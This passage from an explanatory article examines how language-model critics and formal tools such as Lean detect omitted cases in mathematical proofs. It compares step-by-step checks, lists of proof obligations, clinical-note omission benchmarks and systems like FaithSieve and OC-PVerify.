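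5. **Solutions.** Does the step list the solutions? If so, has the argument ruled out all others?

Here is a faulty solution to the problem of finding all real numbers x with x³ = x|x|:

1. Dividing both sides by x gives x² = |x|.
2. For x > 0, this becomes x² = x, so x = 1.
3. Therefore the only solution is x = 1.

| Step | Questions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Division | x might be 0. Substituting x = 0 gives 0 = 0, so the step has lost a solution. |
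| 2 | Division | Going from x² = x to x = 1 divides by x, which is safe because x is positive here. |
| 3 | Cases, solutions | The argument treats only positive x. For negative x, the equation x² = −x gives x = −1, which also works. |

The correct answer is −1, 0 and 1. A critic that stopped at the first error would report the lost zero but miss the negative case, so the checklist works best when the critic reads to the end.

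The critic can answer the division question by reading only step 1, where the word "dividing" already prompts the check. The questions about cases and solutions are harder because, at step 3, the critic has to recall that x can be any real number and compare this with the values the steps cover. The checklist shows the critic when to make that comparison but does not supply the missing case.

A fair test would also include sound arguments that look incomplete. For example, the earlier proof that x² ≥ x, with one case for x ≥ 1 and another for x ≤ 0, is complete if x must be an integer. A critic that rejects it for having only two cases has become stricter but not more accurate.

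### What a check of each step cannot see

Some omissions leave every step correct, including the last. Take the claim that an integer is divisible by 24 if and only if it is divisible by both 4 and 6, with this proof:

1. Let n = 24k for some integer k.
2. Then n = 4 · 6k, so n is divisible by 4.
3. Also n = 6 · 4k, so n is divisible by 6.

All three steps are valid, and none of the five questions applies. The proof has no separate cases, endpoints, division, appeal to symmetry or list of solutions. But it establishes only one direction of the claim, and the other direction is false, because 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24.

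ParaStepVerifier's rule for combining its verdicts makes the problem explicit. If V(sᵢ) is 1 when step i is correct and 0 when it is not, the verdict on the whole solution is the product

V(s₁) · V(s₂) · … · V(sₙ).

The product for this proof is 1 · 1 · 1 = 1, so a critic that judges every step correctly must accept it. A more capable model would also accept it, unless it broke the rule and blamed a valid step. If the writer had added "this proves the claim", the critic could have rejected that step as false, as in the running example.

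A sixth question, about "if and only if", would catch this proof. Other incomplete proofs would still get through, such as one that concludes a circle has the smallest perimeter without showing that a smallest perimeter exists. As with answer keys, checking the items on the page can't show that none is missing. According to *Grading the Graders* (2026), establishing completeness requires restating the property in a form a mechanical procedure can decide, which can be hard for a research-level proof.

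The remaining option within a prompt is to ask one question about the whole argument. Nie and colleagues do this with their TASK_INCOMPLETE category, which also covers a solution that states its final answer without the central justification. Entailment Analysis, one of the eight prompts in Naik and colleagues' ensemble, has the critic write down what the problem requires, what the proof proves, and then any gap between the two. For the proof about 24, the critic would write that the problem requires an equivalence and that the proof proves only one implication.

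## Does listing what must be proved, and checking each item, work better?

A critic that reads the faulty proof about divisibility by 24 one step at a time finds nothing wrong, because every step is right. It could instead start from the claim, list everything a proof must establish, and look for each item in the text. In the most careful test, on clinical notes, this method caught between a quarter and just over a third of the omissions with few false alarms, while ordinary judges did little better than chance. The evidence on mathematical proofs is thinner. A proof assistant keeps the list automatically, so a case can be missed only if the formal statement of the claim leaves it out.

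### The method on the running example

The method has three stages:

1. List the proof obligations. Some come from the claim. An "if and only if" requires two implications, and "find all solutions" requires showing that each listed solution works and that there are no others. Others come from the way the argument proceeds. A case split requires exhaustiveness, a division requires a nonzero divisor, and "without loss of generality" requires reach and transfer.
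2. Search the text for a proof of each obligation. A mention is not enough. Step 1 of the running example mentions the remainder of n, but it doesn't say which remainders are possible.
3. Reject the argument if any obligation is unmet.

For the proof about n² − 1, the list has three items:

| Obligation | Where it comes from | Where the text proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Every integer has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 | The case split | Nowhere, and n = 3 shows that it is false |
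| If n = 3k + 1, then n² − 1 is divisible by 3 | The first branch | Step 2 |
| If n = 3k + 2, then n² − 1 is divisible by 3 | The second branch | Step 3 |

The critic can write the first row without thinking of n = 3k, because the row only restates the cases the proof treats and adds the word "every". The error of omission then appears as an error of commission, an explicit false statement that the critic can test like any other.

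If M(oⱼ) is 1 when the text meets obligation oⱼ and 0 when it doesn't, the verdict on an argument with m obligations is

M(o₁) · M(o₂) · … · M(o_m).

This looks like ParaStepVerifier's rule, but the factors are obligations instead of steps, so something missing from the text can contribute a 0. The running example gets 0 · 1 · 1 = 0. The proof about 24 also gets 0 because it is missing an implication.

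The twin proof, about n³ − n, has the same false first row, so a strict critic rejects it too. A more lenient critic could replace that row with a weaker obligation, that the claim holds for any integer the two branches don't cover. The weaker obligation is true for the twin, but the text doesn't prove it, so the critic still needs a standard for what a writer may leave out.

### A controlled test on clinical notes

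Fox and colleagues released 500 pairs of notes and used 495 for evaluation. One note in each pair is complete and the other has a single error. Ordinary judges were close to guessing when they ranked the pairs with omissions.

They first tried five kinds of remedy that kept the judge's basic task the same:

- telling the judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy;
- asking for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no;
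- asking eight times and combining the answers;
- rewording the instructions about omissions;
- letting a program called GEPA rewrite the prompt, keeping the versions that scored better.

None of these gave a usable detector. Most only changed how many notes the judge flagged, whether or not anything was missing. Judges then listed the facts in the transcript and checked the note for each one. The table shows how often several methods flagged a note judged on its own, without the other note in its pair for comparison.

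| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and completeness, eight calls | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes or no on accuracy and completeness, eight calls | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Existing accuracy judge, told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| Prompt from GEPA, without reasoning | 23.0% | 21.9% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Prompt from GEPA, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

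The separate checks found about as many omissions as the existing judge, with less than a quarter of the false alarms. In this method, one model call extracts the facts from the transcript without seeing the note, so the note can't influence the list. A second call removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A judge then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

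That last rule matters a great deal because each note had about 38 facts, so one missing fact hardly changes the average. In a smaller test, complete notes covered 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. A proof with 37 obligations met and one unmet would also have a high average, so it makes sense to reject a proof for a single failure.

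The list helps, but a separate verdict on each item helps more. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, it ranked 63% of the omission pairs correctly, compared with 57% without the list. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact, with a similar list, raised this to 79%. They estimate that the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. A critic that lists what a proof must establish but then gives only an overall judgment would miss most of the benefit.

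The GEPA prompt does everything in one call. The program could have written any instructions, and the ones it produced tell the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one. This only worked when the judge had room to reason. The listing may not be the reason for the 36.9%, since a plain prompt with the same reasoning allowance ranked pairs just as well (67% for both). The GEPA prompt differed in that the judge gave nearly all complete notes a perfect 10, so any lower score could serve as a warning. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain prompt would do the same with reasoning.

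Fox and colleagues also chose the flagging rules for both successful methods after seeing some of the results, which could have inflated the scores. This probably didn't happen for the separate checks, since the rule caught 27.8% of the omissions in notes Fox and colleagues hadn't used to choose it. The separate checks also resemble the way they built the benchmark, which could give this method an unfair advantage. But a cruder fact-checking recipe with entirely different prompts ranked omission pairs about as well.

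The thresholds did not carry over to 261 notes from commercial products. The separate checks flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of those with no verified fault. The GEPA prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes leave out many things, so a critic with a list finds something missing more often.

Looking for omissions can also distract from false statements. When Fox and colleagues ranked notes by the share of facts covered, the system correctly ordered only 66% of the pairs with added or altered content, worse than any of their eight ordinary designs. A note with an invented symptom can still cover every fact on the list. Likewise, a proof critic that checks only the listed obligations could overlook a false line that none of them depends on, so it makes sense to run an ordinary error check as well.

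### Why a theorem supplies a list less readily

The list of facts to check can be drawn from the consultation transcript before anyone writes the note. The facts appear there in plain words, and the same list can be used for every note about that consultation. Fox and colleagues tested their extraction method on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had recorded.

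The theorem "n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every integer n" states what must be proved, but not which cases a proof must cover. The twin has to cover n = 3k because its writer chose to split the integers by remainder. Another writer could avoid these cases by pointing out that the factors n − 1, n and n + 1 are consecutive, so one of them is a multiple of 3. For each new proof, a critic therefore has to derive part of the list from the proof itself.

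Checking the items is also harder for proofs than for clinical notes. A judge can simply look for an allergy in a note, but deciding whether an argument proves that its cases are exhaustive requires mathematical reasoning. A critic of proofs also has to excuse the omission of steps that a reader can easily fill in, whereas nobody can work out a patient's missing allergy from the rest of the note.

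### Rejecting a proof on one objection

Some methods for proofs use the strict verdict without the list. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, check a proof several times and reject it if any pass finds an error. They compare three versions:

- The simple version reads the whole proof several times.
- The vertical version divides the proof into short chunks and has the model concentrate on one at a time.
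- The progressive version starts with the whole proof, then examines halves, then quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With three rounds, it makes at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding the error in a flawed proof and a 2% chance of objecting to a sound one. If the checks are independent and one objection is enough to reject a proof, seven checks reject 92% of the flawed proofs (1 − 0.7⁷) and 13% of the sound ones (1 − 0.98⁷). A majority vote among the same seven would reject only 13% of the flawed proofs, because most checks miss the error.

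The measured gains are smaller but substantial. On 300 solutions to Olympiad-level problems, GPT-5 mini rejected about 68% of the flawed proofs with a single check and 84% with the progressive version, but the share of sound proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

Part of that drop may reflect faulty labels. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected although the benchmark marked them correct. GPT-5 had found a critical fault in 9 of them, a category that includes skipped steps that are hard to fill in. Its objections were minor in another 9 and baseless in only 2. With the smaller model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless, so the strict rule suits only critics whose objections are usually right.

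It is unclear how much this helps with missing cases. Huang and colleagues don't report results by type of error. Repetition works best when each pass might notice something different, but in the moral reasoning tests by Park and colleagues, five calls in a row missed more than half of the omissions. Reading the parts more closely doesn't obviously help either. In the running example, the chunks containing steps 2 and 3 are fine however closely you read them.

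### Adding a list of obligations

*Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage* (2026) combines listing what must be proved with checking it. The paper points out that one fatal fault is enough to reject a proof, but accepting it requires every theorem's conditions, every case split and every link to the conclusion to be in order. Its method, OC-PVerify, extracts the obligations most likely to fail and rejects the proof at the first one that does. It then checks that the objection matches what the proof says. An optional last stage looks for fatal obligations missing from the list.

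In mathematics, listing what must be proved has not clearly beaten repeated searching for errors so far. On the first 50 solutions from a benchmark of graded Olympiad proofs, OC-PVerify raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, a difference of four solutions that could be chance. On the larger run of 300, the most accurate method, at 90%, was a progressive baseline that doesn't start from such a list.

A related approach is to rewrite the proof so that its obligations are visible. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (May 2026), a language model turns a proof into modules, each of the form

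(P, c, π),

where P is the set of premises, c the conclusion and π the argument, all in ordinary language. Another call checks each module separately. When a module uses the conclusion of an earlier one, the critic must check that the argument has first established the earlier module's premises. A final call decides which objections are serious enough to count.

This rule would expose the missing case in the running example. One module would have the premise n = 3k + 1 and another the premise n = 3k + 2. The main module starts from an arbitrary integer n, so it can use those two modules only after showing that n satisfies one of their premises. It can't show this, because n might be 3k.

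In a published example, one part of a proof shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later part treats this as meaning that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} has members of both signs but contains no number together with its negative. The critic caught the difference with the two statements side by side in one module.

The most informative test of the method used 16 research-level proofs in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5 as the critic and one run each, the method found 66% of the errors (16), compared with 54% (13) for a direct reading of the proof. About three-quarters of the objections were right in both cases. Further runs raised the method's share of errors found to 71% but barely changed the share for direct reading.

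A second test used 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. With a smaller model and eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors, though the modular method found more. On Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps. None of these results separates missing cases from other errors.

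Rewriting a proof can fill a gap before the critic sees it. A model that turns the running example into modules may add one for the missing case, n = 3k, and the critic would then check a better proof than the writer wrote. To prevent this, the researchers have a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and undo any differences. Without this comparison, the method did worse on Hard2Verify, but still better than a direct reading.

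### What a proof assistant requires

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the list of obligations is part of the software. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, describe the state of a Lean proof as a collection of goals, each consisting of some assumptions and a statement still to prove. They write a goal as

{h₁, …, h_m} ⊢ g,

where the h's are the assumptions and g is the target. Each command solves a goal or replaces it with others, and the proof is complete only when no goals remain.

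If the writer of the running example splits the integers by their remainder on division by 3, Lean produces three goals:

- n = 3k ⊢ n² − 1 is divisible by 3
- n = 3k + 1 ⊢ n² − 1 is divisible by 3
- n = 3k + 2 ⊢ n² − 1 is divisible by 3

Steps 2 and 3 prove the last two goals. The first remains, and no proof can close it because the statement is false. If the writer uses only two cases, Lean requires a proof that every integer falls into one of them, which is the false claim in the first row of the table above. In the twin, the goal for n = 3k takes one line to prove, but the writer still has to supply it.

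Lean treats "without loss of generality" much like the Isabelle command mentioned earlier. According to the documentation for Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, the command "wlog h : P" adds the assumption P to the main goal and creates a second goal for the case where P is false. To prove the second goal, the writer may use the fact that the claim holds whenever P does, usually together with a symmetry.

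For the faulty proof that (a − b)(b − c)(a − c) ≥ 0, P is the assumption a ≥ b ≥ c. The main goal is easy to prove, but the second cannot be proved because the inequality fails for triples such as (1, 2, 0). For Schur's inequality, the writer can prove the second goal by reordering the variables.

Division works differently, because Lean allows dividing by zero. Mathlib defines the inverse of 0 as 0, so x/0 = 0 for every x. The safeguard is in the cancellation rules, which require a proof that a ≠ 0 to go from ab = ac to b = c. Someone who tries to solve x² = x by writing it as x · x = x · 1 and cancelling x must therefore prove that x ≠ 0, which they can't do. Mathlib's rules that a/a = 1 and that (a/b) · b = a have similar conditions.

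In Lean, some rules about division hold even when the divisor is 0. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c as the standard example. When c = 0, both sides are 0. This saves the work of proving that c ≠ 0, but it means that a formal statement can differ from the ordinary one it resembles. For example, x = 0 is a solution of 1/x = 0 in Lean, although the equation has no solution in ordinary mathematics.

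Lean also catches the remaining two kinds of omission, as long as the formal statement is right. To claim that 2 is the maximum of x³ − 3x on [−2, 3], the writer has to prove that x³ − 3x ≤ 2 for every x in the interval, which is false at x = 3. To claim that (2, 2) is the only integer solution of xy = x + y, the writer has to derive x = y = 2 from the equation, which is impossible because (0, 0) is also a solution.

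### Using Lean to check an ordinary proof

Most proofs are in prose, and translating the claim into Lean to see whether the software can prove it is not enough to check them. An automated prover would easily show that n³ − n is always divisible by 3, which would confirm the twin's claim but not show whether the twin's four steps prove it.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by translating only small pieces of the argument. Their system, FaithSieve, uses a language model to break a proof into transitions between states like those in Lean. It looks for suspicious transitions and turns each one into an obligation that depends on the type of transition. A new fact must follow from what came before, a newly introduced object must have the required properties, and the cases in a case split must be valid and cover every possibility. The system then tries to prove or refute each obligation, using Lean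 for anything beyond plain arithmetic.

In the running example, the case split should produce the obligation "every integer has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2", which Lean could refute with a counterexample. This happens only if the system first flags the transition as suspicious. On 350 Olympiad-style proofs, it selected only 31.5% of the transitions for closer checking. In a human review of 25 flawed proofs, the selected transitions included the first error in 23 of them.

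With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, FaithSieve named the right first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, for 81.4% of the Olympiad-style proofs. GPT-5.4 alone managed 72.3%. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. But nearly all of the improvement in the overall verdicts came from sound proofs:

| | GPT-5.4 alone | FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style: sound proofs rejected | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 |
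| Olympiad-style: flawed proofs accepted | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 |
| University-level: sound proofs rejected | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
| University-level: flawed proofs accepted | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |

FaithSieve cut false rejections by more than half but did not reduce false acceptances. Reducing false acceptances would matter more if critics mainly fail on omissions by accepting them. However, GPT-5.4 already caught about 95% of the flawed proofs, which came from the much older GPT-4o, so there was little room to improve. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the flawed proofs had a missing case or how often the check on case splits found one.

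The extra checking also uses many more tokens. In a test on 50 problems, FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as asking the model directly.

### When the formal statement drops the case

A Lean proof establishes only the formal statement. Suppose a model translates the claim of the running example as "for every integer n that is not a multiple of 3, n² − 1 is divisible by 3". This is true, and the algebra in steps 2 and 3 is enough to prove it, so Lean reports no remaining goals. The missing case is now left out of the statement itself, and Lean cannot detect that omission.

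Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that a judge is still needed only to decide whether a formal theorem is the one its author meant. Lean can check the proof mechanically, but no formal test can check whether the theorem matches the author's intent. On this view, benchmarks that grade prose proofs measure a skill that formal checking will soon replace. Miranda concedes that models are not yet good at the remaining task, and says that agents asked for a formal theorem that covers all the obligations mostly fail.

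The argument is persuasive for mathematics that people can readily formalize. It is less persuasive where Lean's library doesn't yet have the necessary definitions, which *Pseudo-Formalization* gives as a reason for staying with prose. It also doesn't help a teacher or referee who wants to know whether a particular written argument is complete.

FaithSieve includes a check for unfaithful translations. A language model compares the formal statement with the original obligation and gives it the score

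S = √(S_prem · S_conc) · S_hol.

S_prem averages how well the formal version preserves each premise of the original, S_conc does the same for the conclusion, and S_hol is an overall rating. S_prem and S_conc cover only items in the original, so the added condition "n is not a multiple of 3" gets no score of its own. The checker has to notice it while judging another item, such as whether "n is an integer" was preserved, or when giving the overall rating.

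Two experts reviewed 135 translated statements and judged 20 unfaithful. The checker had accepted 13 of those, including five that added or strengthened an assumption, which makes a translation cover fewer cases. Checking the translations is still worthwhile, because without that check GPT-5.4's accuracy at naming the first wrong step fell to 70.9%, slightly below its score with no formal checking.

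### Can the list be incomplete too?

The most serious objection to this method is that a critic that overlooks a case in a proof may also leave it off the list. Chen and colleagues' Observation 2 applies to a list of obligations as much as to an answer key, because checking the listed items can't show that none is missing.

The objection is weaker if the critic doesn't have to name the cases or guess which one the writer forgot. The five kinds of omission can occur in endless ways, but a fixed rule can produce one obligation for each kind. For a case analysis, the writer must show that the listed cases cover every possibility. The rule produces the same kind of sentence whether the cases are three remainders or infinitely many real numbers.

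*ProofSketcher* (2026) goes further by not relying on a language model to list what must be proved. A model writes a proof sketch in a restricted format, and a small trusted program expands each part into obligations by fixed rules. A split on a condition c always produces two obligations, one assuming c and one assuming that c is false, so the cases are exhaustive by construction. If the running example splits on n = 3k + 1, the second branch must cover every other integer. Step 3 covers only those of the form 3k + 2, so that branch remains unproved.

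These rules depend on someone recognizing the structure of the argument. A program can detect a case split in a formal sketch, but a critic reading prose has to work out that "consider the remainder" begins a case split. A rule about case splits would not apply to the circle proof by o4-mini, which lists no cases.

A critic can guard against this by adding one more obligation, that everything the text proves together implies the claim. This would expose the missing existence proof in the argument that the circle has the smallest perimeter for its area. The added obligation would in principle catch every omission, but deciding whether the implication holds can be as hard as judging the original proof, and a critic that tends to fill in missing steps could do so here too.

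An incomplete list can still be useful. Checking notes against Fox and colleagues' imperfect lists gave far better detection than asking an open question about completeness. But a list that is too long can cause false alarms. When they flagged notes for missing moderately important facts as well as critical ones, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but the system also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes. Similarly, a critic that listed every skipped line of algebra as an obligation would reject most readable proofs.

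The best protection against omissions is a list of what must be proved, written by someone other than the critic. When OC-PVerify had a grading rubric, which lists what a solution must contain, its audit of which solutions deserved full credit reached 96% accuracy with no false acceptances. Rubrics are available for competition problems but usually not for new theorems.
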